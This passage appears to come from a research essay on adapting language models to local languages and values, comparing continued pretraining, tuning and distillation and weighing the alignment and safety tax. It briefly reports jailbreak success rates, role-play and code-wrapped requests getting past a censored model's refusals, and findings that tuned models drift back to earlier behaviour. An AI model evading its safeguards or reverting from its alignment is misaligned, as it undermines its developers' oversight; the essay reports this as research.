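Li, Kang and De Bie (2026) ran the most direct test in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*. They gave models moral dilemmas in English or Chinese and separately told them which of the two languages to reason in. The language of the reasoning accounted for roughly twice as much of the variation in verdicts as the language of the dilemma. This suggests that testing models with questions in the local language could miss much of language's effect on their verdicts if the language they reason in is ignored.

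The experiment covers only two languages, and an explanation a model writes on request may differ from a reasoning model's thinking trace. English reasoning also doesn't necessarily make the verdicts more Western, since they could change without moving closer to the views of either language's speakers.

Reasoning in a local language may do little to give a model local values. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) asked 13 open models to judge moral scenarios in six languages and reason in the language of the question. The models' judgments varied substantially between languages, but their arguments varied less. In one Qwen model that the researchers examined more closely, arguments from an action's consequences dominated in five of the languages, including Arabic and Chinese, while arguments from duty dominated in Hindi. The values behind the judgments only occasionally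 matched those of the corresponding human communities. Because the researchers changed the languages of the question and the reasoning together, their results can't isolate the effect of the reasoning language.

A reasoning trace in the local language may still have foreign origins. L2-Thinker learned to reason in 44 languages from translations of English reasoning, much of it written by gpt-oss-120b. A Thai user could read its trace, but the way it approached a family dispute might still come from an American model. On two tests of everyday and cultural knowledge, L2-Thinker scored slightly lower than its counterpart that reasons in English (70.7 against 72.3, and 39.8 against 42.6). Tam and colleagues found that using the local language raised cultural knowledge scores by 1.0 point in southern Europe and 2.9 in Oceania, but not consistently elsewhere. These tests mostly measure whether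 a model knows local customs, not whether it endorses them.

Tam and colleagues also measured how often toxic prompts got past their models' refusals. In six of the seven languages, success rates with English and local-language reasoning traces differed by no more than one percentage point on average. The exception was Russian, where 11.5% of the prompts succeeded with English traces and 16.1% with Russian ones. At least for this kind of refusal, changing the language of the trace mostly preserved the base model's defaults.

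A laboratory could test the effect on values directly by giving a localized model the same survey questions in Japanese twice, once with English traces and once with Japanese ones. It could then compare both sets of answers with those of Japanese and American respondents. If English traces moved the model's answers towards the American ones, a developer who kept English traces for accuracy would also be preserving foreign values, perhaps unintentionally.

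The model would have to reason during the test, because reasoning can change the values it expresses. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) compared answers with and without step-by-step reasoning and found small shifts in all ten value types it measured. The weight given to pleasure and achievement increased most. The Thomson team tested its models' new stances with reasoning switched off, so its results may not hold when the models reason first.

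## Better multilingual base models and the need for heavy localization

In October 2024, the Swallow team released Llama 3.1 Swallow 70B, a model adapted to Japanese. Swallow LLM reports that it averaged 59.3 on the team's own Japanese tests, below the 62.3 of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, a general multilingual model that nobody had specially adapted to Japanese. A laboratory in that position might gain more from switching to a better base model than from training a weaker one on another hundred billion tokens of Japanese.

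The averages don't show that the models were better at different skills, though. Among the smaller models, Qwen2.5 7B was better at mathematics, general knowledge and coding, while Llama 3.1 Swallow 8B was better at facts about Japan, summarizing and translating into Japanese. Qwen's lead at the larger size may also have come mostly from skills that have little to do with Japan.

The team was also surprised that Meta's own chat-tuned Llama 3.1 70B averaged higher in Japanese than the chat-tuned Swallow version, 59.5 to 58.9. The Swallow version did slightly better on knowledge of Japan but worse on coding, which the team thinks better tuning could fix.

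### What current base models cover

Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages and dialects, according to AFPBB News' *【三里河中国経済観察】中国の「トークン」海外展開、東南アジアの現地語AIモデルを後押し* (2026), a promotional article from the state-run China News Service. Google's Gemma 3 supports more than 100 languages, according to AI Singapore's *Model Card for Gemma-SEA-LION-v4-27B* (2025).

These counts don't show how well a model handles each language. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 models, for example, were good at Indonesian but very poor at Burmese before AI Singapore adapted them. OpenAI's gpt-oss models gained much more knowledge of Japan from the Swallow team's training than Qwen3 did, probably because they started with less, although the team also trained gpt-oss on twice as much text. In Japanese tests run by the company Shisa.AI and reported in *Shisa V2*, Qwen2.5 scored 65.3 with 7 billion parameters, while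 Mistral's Nemo scored 58.4 with 12 billion.

National projects may be pushing foreign developers to improve their models. Leslie Teo, who heads SEA-LION, argues in an interview for a Taiwanese magazine (何's *AI連何時會吃榴槤都懂！新加坡讓巨頭繞不過它*) that once a region has its own leaderboard, models such as Gemini, Claude and Qwen all start getting better at its languages.

### What a model learns only from local text

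Better base models reduce the need for heavy localization only if they can learn the missing skills from other languages. In *Why We Build Local Large Language Models*, Saito, Mizuki and colleagues (2024) studied which skills transfer by running 35 pretrained models on 19 Japanese and English tests. The set included English models, multilingual models, models adapted to Japanese, and Japanese models trained from scratch.

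Some skills hardly depended on the language. Across the 35 models, the correlation between English and Japanese scores was 0.91 for exam questions, 0.94 for school mathematics and 0.98 for coding, where 1 is a perfect match. Scores for Japanese facts and for translation into Japanese correlated much more weakly with the other tests. One test of Japanese facts correlated negatively with most of the English tests.

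The team then looked for a few underlying abilities that could explain all 19 scores. Its method, principal component analysis, approximates model $i$'s standardized score on test $j$ as

$$\hat{x}_{ij} \approx \sum_{k=1}^{4} s_{ik}\,u_{jk},$$

where $s_{ik}$ is how much of ability $k$ the model has and $u_{jk}$ is how strongly the test depends on that ability. Four abilities accounted for about 91% of the variation. The first was a general ability that raised scores on most tests in both languages. The second mattered mainly for Japanese facts and translation into Japanese.

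To see where these abilities came from, the team estimated how much computation each model had spent on a language $\ell$ by multiplying its number of weights $N$ by its training tokens in that language:

$$\text{budget}_\ell = N D_\ell.$$

General ability rose with the logarithm of the English budget (a correlation of 0.92). The Japanese ability rose with the Japanese budget (0.78) and was almost unrelated to the English budget (0.16). A developer who wants better mathematics in Japanese can therefore rely largely on English text, but more English text will do little to improve the model's knowledge of Japanese history.

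These are correlations between finished models, so they can't prove that English training improves Japanese mathematics. A skilled laboratory may simply do well at everything. The Japanese mathematics, coding and exam tests are also translations of the English ones, which could make skills look more transferable than they are. Saito and colleagues checked that chance differences between questions were too small to explain the pattern, but the shared content could still have contributed to it. The Swallow team's own training runs support the finding, since Japanese web text greatly improved factual knowledge but not coding.

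The study left out safety and bias, which the team considers a matter for later tuning. It therefore doesn't show whether values transfer from English, as coding skill does, or depend on local text, as knowledge of Japan does.

### Tuning without continued pretraining

Shisa.AI has stopped using continued pretraining (CPT) for its main models. It had enlarged the vocabulary of its first model to handle Japanese more efficiently, but says in *Shisa V1 7B V2.1* that it abandoned this approach because restoring the model's performance afterwards took too much CPT. For version 2, it only tuned existing chat models. In its model card for *shisa-v2-qwen2.5-32b*, the company describes CPT as costly and says that newer open models had learned from more Japanese text, had more efficient tokenizers and wrote better Japanese.

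The table shows Japanese averages before and after tuning, from *Shisa V2*.

| Base model | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 65.3 | 71.1 | 5.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.4 | 70.8 | 17.4 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 58.4 | 72.8 | 14.4 |
| Phi-4 14B (Microsoft) | 72.5 | 75.9 | 3.4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 66.8 | 77.0 | 10.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.8 | 79.7 | 7.0 |

Qwen2.5 7B led Llama 3.1 8B by 12 points before tuning, but the two were almost equal afterwards. Tuning can't have added much to Llama's knowledge of Japanese, so it probably made the model better at using the knowledge it already had. However, Shisa.AI chose and ran the tests itself. It also gives English averages only for the finished models, so the results don't show how much of their English ability they kept.

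Tuning needs far less data than CPT. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, notes that the company published a tuning set of 180,000 examples. But larger models still take more computation to tune. *Shisa V2 405B* reports that tuning the largest version, based on Llama 3.1 405B, took more than 50 times as much computation as tuning the 70B version.

AI Singapore has used both routes. For the Gemma version of SEA-LION v4, released in August 2025, it still trained on about 500 billion tokens. Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore* reports that Gemma 3's tokenizer needed no changes and that the model had probably already seen the good public text in more widely spoken languages. For Indonesian, text that was new to the model helped more than text it had likely seen. The main difficulty during continued pretraining was preserving the model's existing abilities.

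The Qwen version of v4 used less text. Nguyen and colleagues describe about 100 billion tokens of continued pre-training, while AFPBB News describes a similar amount as part of post-training. "Post-training" therefore doesn't always mean a small intervention.

In May 2026, AI Singapore dropped continued pretraining (CPT) for one of its models. *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT* describes how the laboratory adapted Qwen3.6 27B using only distillation and merging. The teacher was a Qwen model with 397 billion weights, and the distillation used a set of instructions for Southeast Asia.

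Four months later, AI Singapore went back to CPT for SEA-LION v4.8, which it based on Nemotron. Nemotron's weak Burmese and Tamil may have been one reason. If so, how much training a project needs depends on its base model, and a laboratory that changes base models may have to go back to heavier training.

### Translated sentences in place of local text

A laboratory that still needs CPT may be able to use much less text. Nguyen and colleagues developed OpenSeal from OLMo 2, an English-only model with public training data. They trained it on English sentences paired with their equivalents in nine Southeast Asian languages and Chinese.

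They first tried five data mixes on a model with 1 billion weights, using 10 billion tokens each time. A quarter of every mix was replayed English text, and the rest was ordinary text, sentence pairs, or both in different orders. They scored translations with BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely the wording matches a reference translation. Translation from English scored 12.5 with ordinary text alone and 24.1 with pairs alone, which was slightly more than with any combination of the two.

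The final OpenSeal model has 7 billion weights and trained on 34.7 billion tokens, including the replay. Training took 180 hours on eight GPUs and cost less than $12,000 at commercial rates. This is still heavy localization, but it used only about 7% as much text as Sailor2. OpenSeal translated into English better than Sailor2 (38.0 against 36.4) and from English equally well. It scored lower than Sailor2 on a test of common sense (70.2 against 74.5).

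The sentences in each pair had to match. When the team replaced the Southeast Asian half of each pair with unrelated text in the same language, the score for translation into English fell from 38.0 to 23.2.

OpenSeal was trained on translated sentence pairs throughout, so its skill at translation is unsurprising. Training on pairs clearly beat training on ordinary text on only one of the three reasoning tests. The team didn't test knowledge of local facts, which Saito and colleagues found to depend most on local text. Sentence pairs may be an efficient way to connect a new language to what a model has already learned in English, without teaching it much about the country.

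### Training from scratch

Some countries avoid foreign base models. Japan's National Institute of Informatics released two LLM-jp-4 models on April 3, 2026 (JST, *NII develops new domestic LL trained on a high-quality corpus*, 2026). India's Sarvam has also trained its own models from scratch.

NII's *Release of New Japanese LLMs, "LLM-jp-4 8B" and "LLM-jp-4 32B-A3B"* reports training the models on about 12 trillion tokens. In an evaluation of conversations graded by GPT-5.4, the 8B model scored 7.54 out of 10 in Japanese and 7.79 in English, compared with 7.14 and 7.69 for Alibaba's Qwen3 8B. On 42 other datasets, the new models performed about as well in Japanese as Qwen3 8B and gpt-oss-20b.

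That is progress for the project, whose earlier report, *LLM-jp* (2024), concluded that continuing to train English models was more effective for performance in English. But the new models needed an enormous amount of training to roughly match models that anyone can download for free.

NII doesn't state a cost in money, but a standard rule estimates training computation as $6ND$, where $D$ is the total number of tokens. For the 8B model, this gives

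$$6 \times (8.6 \times 10^{9}) \times (11.7 \times 10^{12}) \approx 6 \times 10^{23}$$

operations, about 400 times as many as for OpenSeal. At the same price per operation, the final training run would cost around $5 million. This is a very rough figure, and it leaves out data, staff and failed experiments, which made up most of the cost of Thomson. NII is also developing a model that would use about 31 billion weights for each token and need 3.6 times as much computation for the same text.

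Reusing earlier work can reduce the cost. The *PLaMo 2 Technical Report* (Preferred Networks, 2025) describes reusing weights and removing parts of larger models. The company's 8B model performed about as well as its earlier 100B model.

The ability to train from scratch can be useful even to a laboratory that rarely does it. SEA-LION began by training its own models from scratch and now mostly adapts Gemma and Qwen. Teo told 何 that the team could go back to its earlier approach in the worst case, and that foreign suppliers know this when they set their prices.

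### Where heavy localization still helps

In a language that base models already handle well, the strongest remaining reason for heavy localization is to teach the model local facts. Swallow LLM tested its 8B version of Qwen3 after each stage of training. Translation and knowledge of Japan improved during CPT and changed little during supervised fine-tuning (SFT) or reinforcement learning. But knowledge improved by only about 4 points after 200 billion tokens, and rinna's Bakeneko also did well on Japanese facts after just 18 billion. A developer could also let the model look facts up in a database.

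The case is stronger for languages that base models handle badly. The table gives BLEU scores from Nguyen and colleagues' tests of translation into English. SeaLLMs 3 is the lightest adaptation, because Alibaba's researchers trained only a tiny part of the model.

| Model | Base | CPT tokens | Indonesian | Thai | Tamil | Burmese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeaLLMs 3 7B | Qwen2 | — | 41.5 | 29.0 | 12.9 | 7.6 |
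| Sailor2 8B | Qwen2.5 | 500B | 46.3 | 32.8 | 28.6 | 24.7 |
| SEA-LION v3.5 8B | Llama | 200B | 42.8 | 30.1 | 26.5 | 20.9 |
| OpenSeal 7B | OLMo 2 | 34.7B | 49.5 | 35.1 | 33.5 | 22.4 |
| OpenSeal's method with ordinary text | OLMo 2 | 34.7B | 41.6 | 27.8 | 21.8 | 10.9 |

Sailor2 beat SeaLLMs 3 by 5 points in Indonesian and 17 in Burmese. Heavy training seems to matter much more for Burmese, but it can't explain the whole difference, because Sailor2 also did far better in Tamil, which its developers didn't train it on. Its newer base model may account for some of the gain in both languages.

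The two OLMo 2 rows give a cleaner comparison, because the models differ only in their training data. Training on sentence pairs doubled the Burmese score. Ordinary Burmese text is so scarce that the team's sentence pairs contained more Burmese (1.2 billion tokens) than the public collection of Southeast Asian web text the team used (0.8 billion). For such languages, better data may help more than repeating the little text that exists.

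### What lighter training leaves in place

A laboratory that skips CPT and only tunes a model doesn't train it on billions of tokens that could overwrite its English. This removes the main source of forgetting, although Chen and colleagues found that SFT can also quickly damage general skills. If fear of forgetting keeps value changes shallow, laboratories that skip CPT should be willing to change values further.

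AI Singapore's v4.5 doesn't fit that prediction well. The lab avoided the risks of CPT, but it warns in the model card that the model "has not been aligned for safety" and leaves that work to users.

Lighter training also preserves more of the base model. Shisa.AI started from finished chat models, so its models may keep opinions from the original developers' chat tuning as well as from pretraining. Distillation could strengthen the foreign influence. SEA-LION v4.5 was trained to imitate a larger Qwen model's answers in Southeast Asian languages, so if the Qwen model leans towards one view of marriage or religion, the training rewards the smaller model for leaning the same way. Alibaba also provided technical support for advanced post-training of the Qwen version of SEA-LION v4, according to The Edge Singapore.

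Skipping CPT also removes one source of local values. Saito and colleagues warn that local models will probably absorb the biases and stereotypes in local text, and that this may be unavoidable. The same text presumably carries ordinary local assumptions about work, family and manners. A model trained on billions of Japanese web pages picks up some of these without anyone planning it, whereas a laboratory that only tunes its model has to put them into its training examples.

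Shisa.AI and the Swallow team both started from Meta's chat-tuned Llama 3.3 70B, but only the Swallow team used CPT, so comparing their models would be a fairly direct test of whether light training preserves more of the original model's defaults. If it does, Shisa.AI's model should give answers closer to Meta's than Swallow's does when all three are asked the same questions about values in Japanese. The two teams used different tuning data, which would also affect the answers.

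Translated sentence pairs may bring in less of a local outlook than ordinary local text. Nguyen and colleagues' Thai pairs came from sources that include translations of the Bible and the Quran, film subtitles and TED talks. English was also more dominant in the later layers of the finished model than in those of the version trained on ordinary text, at least on a Chinese test. The team links this to better transfer from English, and that transfer could include attitudes as well as skills.

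Even training from scratch doesn't guarantee local values. LLM-jp-4 has no foreign base model, but the text its developers collected was about 91% English and less than 4% Japanese before they adjusted the proportions for training. They also used text written by other language models.

For laboratories that tune lightly, the choice of base model may therefore affect a model's values more than anything they do afterwards. AI Singapore has used several base models at once for SEA-LION, although Ho (2026), in *Alibaba and Huawei muscle into Singapore's AI market*, described SEA-LION as having swapped Llama for Qwen. Between August 2025 and September 2026, AI Singapore released SEA-LION models based on Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and NVIDIA's Nemotron, and one based on Apertus, a Swiss model. It said it chose Gemma for its language coverage, image processing and manageable size. Users who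 moved from one SEA-LION model to the next may have encountered different foreign defaults each time, even though the name and developer stayed the same.

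## Forgetting from language training versus the cost of changing values

A lab that dislikes its base model's defaults can switch to another base model or try to train different values into the one it has. Premise 3 is that a deep change of values needs the same kind of training as heavy localization, and therefore causes the same damage to English, reasoning and coding.

The Thomson project is one reason to doubt this, because its developers changed two models' political stances with almost no effect on their capabilities. Other developers have changed a model's political or cultural answers without teaching it a language, and most of them report small losses. But changing values sometimes causes large losses. In one experiment, ten minutes of safety training halved a model's reasoning score.

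### What each kind of training changes

Both costs are falls in skill, and the same tests can measure them. *SAVeR²* (2026), which proposes a method of safety training for reasoning models, writes the change in reasoning performance as

$$\Delta_r = J_r(\theta) - J_r(\theta_0),$$

where $\theta_0$ stands for the weights before safety training and $\theta$ for the weights after it. If $\Delta_r$ is negative, its size is the "safety tax", one form of the alignment tax. If $\theta$ instead stands for the weights after continued pretraining (CPT) in Thai, the same formula measures forgetting.

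The training that causes the two costs is very different.

| | Teaching a language | Changing values |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Next-word training on ordinary text | Example answers, pairs of answers or rewards |
| Amount | 100 to 400 billion tokens for most Swallow models with published totals | Often 1,000 to 50,000 examples |
| What is new to the model | Spelling, grammar, vocabulary, local facts | Which of several possible answers to give |
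| What tends to break | Coding, recall of facts, following instructions | Willingness to answer, sometimes the habit of reasoning |

Suppose a laboratory uses 50,000 preference examples of 500 tokens each, or 25 million tokens. A Swallow run of 100 billion tokens is 4,000 times as large, and one of 400 billion is 16,000 times as large. At the same speed per token, value training would take 36 minutes for every 100 days of the smaller language run. Preference training takes extra computation because each example contains two answers and the starting model must process them too, but this increases the time only by a small factor. Reasoning models write longer answers, but even at 5,000 tokens per example, the total would be 250 million, or 1/400 of the smaller Swallow run.

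The model also has less to learn from the value examples. Llama 2 predicted Basque so badly at first that training on a Basque corpus corrected its predictions almost everywhere. By contrast, an English answer about marriage is mostly English that the model already predicts well, so training mainly has to change the words that express the judgment.

### A penalty for moving away from the starting model

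Preference training usually has a safeguard that ordinary CPT lacks. In the reinforcement-learning version, the model writes an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, and a scoring model gives the answer a reward $r(x,y)$. Training then maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_0\right), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right].$$

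Here $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability the model now gives the answer, $\pi_0(y\mid x)$ is the probability the starting model gave it, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose training has made an answer 20 times as likely as before. The logarithm of 20 is about 3, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty is 0.3. The change is worthwhile only if the answer earns at least 0.3 in extra reward.

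The ideal result of this training is

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x) \propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

If every answer to a question earns the same reward, the exponential factor is also the same for each, so the model keeps its original probabilities. In theory, a laboratory can therefore reward a new view of marriage without changing anything else. Direct preference optimization (DPO) has the same penalty built into its formula.

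The protection is incomplete in practice because the penalty applies only to the prompts in the training set. If all the prompts are about politics, the penalty doesn't directly discourage changes in how the model does long division.

### The alignment tax since InstructGPT

OpenAI encountered this problem with one of the first large models it trained on human preferences. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. The team used about 13,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), 33,000 to train the scoring model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. Despite a KL penalty, the model did worse than GPT-3 on two reading tests, a common-sense test and a test of translation from French. The team called this an alignment tax.

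Its remedy was to add a third term to the objective:

$$+\;\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(x)\big].$$

This term rewards the model for predicting text from its original training data, so it is a form of replay. It greatly reduced the capability losses, and people liked the model's answers about as much as before. InstructGPT was mostly learning to follow instructions, though, so its losses don't measure how much capability a model loses from changing its values alone.

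*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) tested three strengths of KL penalty and found that a larger penalty only partly reduced forgetting. Averaging the weights from before and after preference training gave a much better balance between the new behaviour and the old skills. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) notes that a slight loss remains even with such methods. But it assumes part of this conclusion by defining the safety tax as something that safety tuning "inevitably" causes, whereas the definition in *SAVeR²* allows the tax to be zero.

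More recent measurements suggest that the loss of capability from changing values is often close to zero for ordinary chat models. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) compares six preference-training methods on small models, using average scores over eight kinds of task, including mathematics, coding and writing. SmolLM-3B started at 4.84 and finished between 4.59 and 4.94, depending on the method. Llama-3.2-3B started at 6.33, and five of the six methods left it between 6.23 and 6.62.

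The sixth method, ORPO, cut Llama's score to 2.12. A badly chosen setting in that run seems a more likely cause than the method itself, since ORPO did little harm to SmolLM. ORPO has no penalty for moving away from the starting model, but that probably doesn't explain the drop, because SimPO has none either and gave Llama its highest score.

Some individual scores changed in ways the averages don't show. SmolLM's coding score fell by 0.65 to 1.05 points under five of the six methods, while Llama's rose under every method except ORPO. A team that wants to protect one skill would therefore need to check that skill's score.

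### Ten minutes of refusals

Safety training can reduce a reasoning model's capabilities far more. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned s1.1-32B, a reasoning model that another group had built from a Qwen chat model with 32 billion weights. They trained it for five passes on 1,000 harmful questions with safe responses. One version of the training data gave every example a short, fixed thinking trace followed by a refusal, while the other used long traces. The last column of the table shows how often the models gave harmful answers to 1,000 new questions.

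| Model | AIME | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen chat model, before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B with direct refusals | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8% |
| s1.1-32B with long safety reasoning | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8% |

Training the model on direct refusals took ten minutes on eight GPUs. The training made it very safe but worse at reasoning than the chat model it came from. The model's MATH-500 score alone fell by 214 problems, which is too many for chance to explain.

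The amount of training can't explain it either. If the examples averaged 500 tokens, the model trained on 2.5 million tokens at a learning rate of 0.00005. SEA-LION v3's CPT should have moved its weights about 16,000 times as far, by the index the Thomson team used (learning rate multiplied by tokens). Yet the Llama version of SEA-LION lost 11 points in English at that stage, while s1.1-32B lost 31 in reasoning. The tests differ, so the two losses aren't directly comparable, but the index doesn't predict the damage from this kind of data.

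The most likely explanation is that the model learned to stop reasoning at length. Its retraining repeated a short, fixed trace 5,000 times and included no long ones, much as the Swallow team's model was trained on Japanese only in examples without reasoning. On GPQA and AIME, the retrained model scored a little below the original chat model, roughly as expected if it had stopped using its reasoning training. Briefly retraining it on worked reasoning would show whether it still had the skill.

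The results with long safety reasoning also suggest that the loss is not just a result of making a model's values safer. Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment on LIMO32B, another reasoning model built from the same Qwen chat model. Its GPQA score fell from 49.5 to 41.4, while its rate of harmful answers went from 29.5% to 30.5%. The model apparently lost some reasoning ability without becoming safer, although the drop of 16 questions could be partly chance. A third model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, lost only 1 point, and the safety examples probably resembled its own writing because they came from a DeepSeek model in the same family.

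Later methods build on that observation. In *RealSafe-R1*, DeepSeek-R1 writes 15,000 examples of safe reasoning, which are used to train the smaller models distilled from it. Its developers say this doesn't compromise reasoning. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists other approaches, such as freezing the weights that matter most for reasoning. It also cites work in which shorter safety traces gave a better balance between safety and reasoning than longer ones. If that is right, the problem with direct refusals may have been that their traces were fixed and nearly empty, not that they were short.

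### Two opposite changes to DeepSeek-R1

The political cases are closer to what a national laboratory might want to do. Developers have tuned DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model with 671 billion weights, both to discuss topics the Chinese government considers sensitive and to avoid them more reliably.

*R1 1776* is the model card for a version of DeepSeek-R1 that Perplexity, an American AI search company, tuned to remove the censorship. According to DeepLearning.AI's *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, experts identified about 300 topics that China censors. Perplexity then collected 40,000 prompts on these topics, wrote factual answers to them with reasoning in R1's usual style, and fine-tuned R1 on the results.

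On a test of 1,000 prompts, the original model censored about 85% of sensitive questions and the new one censored none. Their scores on MMLU (exam questions), DROP (reading) and MATH-500 differed by a few tenths of a point. On AIME, the score fell from 80.96 to 79.8, a drop of less than one question on a 30-question paper. All these figures come from Perplexity.

An outside user's test seemed at first to contradict them. In *This model performs worse in complex problems compared to the DeepSeek R1*, sszymczyk reported that R1 scored 0.780 and R1 1776 scored 0.205 on puzzles about family relationships among 64 people. R1 1776's reasoning began normally, then broke down into missing spaces and misspelled words. Perplexity found a fault in the system running the model. Its own run on a working copy scored 0.775, and when sszymczyk tested the repaired service on puzzles with 128 people, the two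 models did almost equally well. This is one of the few independent checks on any of these projects, and it supports Perplexity's claim. It also shows that a technical fault can easily be mistaken for an alignment tax.

Huawei and Zhejiang University moved R1 in the opposite direction. Their project page, *DeepSeek-R1-Safe 框架*, describes a Chinese and English training set based on laws and "core values", with safe reasoning as well as safe answers. The team used it for supervised training and then reinforcement learning. The Standard's *Chinas Huawei co develops DeepSeek model improves censoring* reports Huawei's claim that the model is "nearly 100 percent successful" at preventing discussion of politically sensitive topics.

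*Huawei Unveils 'Safe' DeepSeek Model to Meet China's AI Rules* (Jackson, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1-Safe stayed within 1% of R1 on tests that included knowledge and mathematics. These are again the developers' figures, and the project page gives no scores to check them against. The model blocked only a little over 40% of attempts to get round its rules, such as role-playing or writing the request in code. Its new behaviour seems to depend on recognizing a forbidden request, which makes the change fairly shallow.

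The telecoms company China Unicom gives more detail about a similar project of its own, whose largest model is also called DeepSeek-R1-Safe. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) describes tuning all the weights of R1 and its six smaller distilled versions on about 50,000 examples. The examples covered Chinese safety rules and values, and the team added worked reasoning because it expected safety data alone to harm the models' reasoning.

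The full R1 became 20 points better at identifying unacceptable content, and 72 points better when the content incited separatism. Across the seven models, the share of risky questions they refused rose from 60.5% to 68.9%. Skills changed little. GPQA score changes ranged from −1.8 points (for the full R1) to +5.0, and the distilled models' MATH-500 score changes ranged from −3.1 to +1.1.

Coding scores fell in all seven models, by 0.3 to 4.1 points, a decline Zhang and colleagues call marginal. If each score were equally likely to rise or fall, all seven would fall only once in 128 tries. The models share training data and test questions, so their results aren't independent, but a small coding loss is probably real.

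Together, these projects are strong evidence that a model's political behaviour can be changed in either direction without greatly damaging its reasoning. The examples all three used to change values included reasoning, unlike the direct refusals that damaged s1.1-32B. None shows that R1's outlook changed beyond the topics it was trained on.

### Tuning on survey answers

A model's cultural values are a better test of how deeply localization has changed it than a list of censored topics, and a prompt doesn't seem to be enough to change those values. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the values of five GPT models resembled those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries, whichever culture the prompt named.

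Researchers have therefore tuned models on answers to the World Values Survey and similar polls. Two early projects, *CultureLLM* (2024) and *CulturePark* (2024), tuned GPT-3.5 and then tested its general skills on BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks. *CultureLLM* also tested school mathematics. Both suggest that cultural tuning might even improve reasoning. That's hard to accept without a comparison model tuned on the same amount of unrelated data, and *CulturePark* used only 100 questions from each task.

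*From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* (2025) gives clearer figures, averaged over ten copies of each model, with each copy tuned to give less weight to one value. Falcon3 7B's score fell from 68.10 to 65.85 on MMLU and from 80.44 to 80.26 on GSM8K (school mathematics). Qwen3 8B's fell from 72.98 to 71.56 on MMLU and from 88.55 to 87.22 on GSM8K.

MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so the losses of 2.3 and 1.4 points on the full test are probably too large to be due to chance. They are much smaller than the 5.0 points that the first 7B Swallow model lost in English, or the 7.3 that Sailor2 lost. The mathematics scores count any answer with the right number, whatever its format, so worse formatting alone would not lower them.

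How much capability a model loses when its values are changed can depend on the survey data used to train it. *From Surveys to Narratives* (2025) tuned Llama 3.1 8B for one culture at a time, with survey answers in either English or the local language. MMLU scores varied considerably with the culture and the language of the data. Since the method stayed the same, this suggests that part of the loss comes from the wording and language of the examples, which a developer can change.

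### The case for treating the costs as one

Both kinds of training change the same weights. The algebra that explains why training on Thai text can damage a model's arithmetic applies equally to training on answers about religion, and the experiment with direct refusals shows that the damage can be severe.

A deep change might also need far more data than any of these projects used. A model's assumptions about normal family life affect its stories, jokes, advice and the names it gives to a husband and wife. It learned these habits from billions of sentences, and 40,000 answers on 300 topics will hardly change them. Ordinary text does seem able to change values more broadly. *The Echoes of Multilinguality* (2024) trained mT5-small, a small multilingual model, on translations of the Bible and the Quran. This shifted the cultural values the model expressed in many languages, mostly bringing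 them closer to what people say in surveys. If deep change requires this kind of text at the scale of pretraining, premise 3 could be right after all.

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) also found evidence that tuned models tend to return to their earlier behaviour, which it calls elasticity. It took earlier and later versions of a model and trained each on the other's data. In every model and dataset tested, moving the later version back towards the earlier one was easier than moving the earlier one forward. Tuned models also returned quickly to their pretrained behaviour when trained in the opposite direction.

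*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) attributes this mainly to the amounts of data involved. Qwen3 was pretrained on 36 trillion tokens, 1.4 million times the 25 million in the example above. On this theory, a more heavily tuned model should return faster, because it has moved further from a stable state. In one experiment that fits the theory, models trained on more good examples behaved better at first but got worse faster when later trained on bad ones.

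These findings concern how long a value lasts, not how much mathematics a model forgets while learning it. A finished model doesn't drift, because its weights stay fixed until someone trains it again. Elasticity matters most for a laboratory that changes values first and then trains on 100 billion tokens of local text. The laboratory may have to repeat the value training at the end, which would add very little to the total training. Elasticity also makes R1 1776 weaker evidence than it looks. The facts about censored events were probably in R1's pretraining data, so the tuning may have mostly removed refusals that were trained in later. Huawei and China Unicom added restrictions instead, and they report similarly small losses.

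New training can damage a model's old skills because both use the same weights. The amount of damage depends on how much the new examples conflict with those skills. Examples that teach values in fluent English with normal reasoning conflict with them much less than Thai web pages or a thousand abrupt refusals do.

The argument about depth is harder to answer, since none of these studies changed a model's whole outlook and then measured its skills. But even if a deep change needs billions of tokens, a laboratory could use English text written from a Thai point of view, which would give the model practice in English while changing what it treats as normal. Such text would be expensive to produce, but it should cause less forgetting than the same amount of Thai. And a laboratory that already trains on billions of tokens of Thai can choose texts that express the values it wants, with little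 further loss of the model's English skills.

### Value changes that do cost capability

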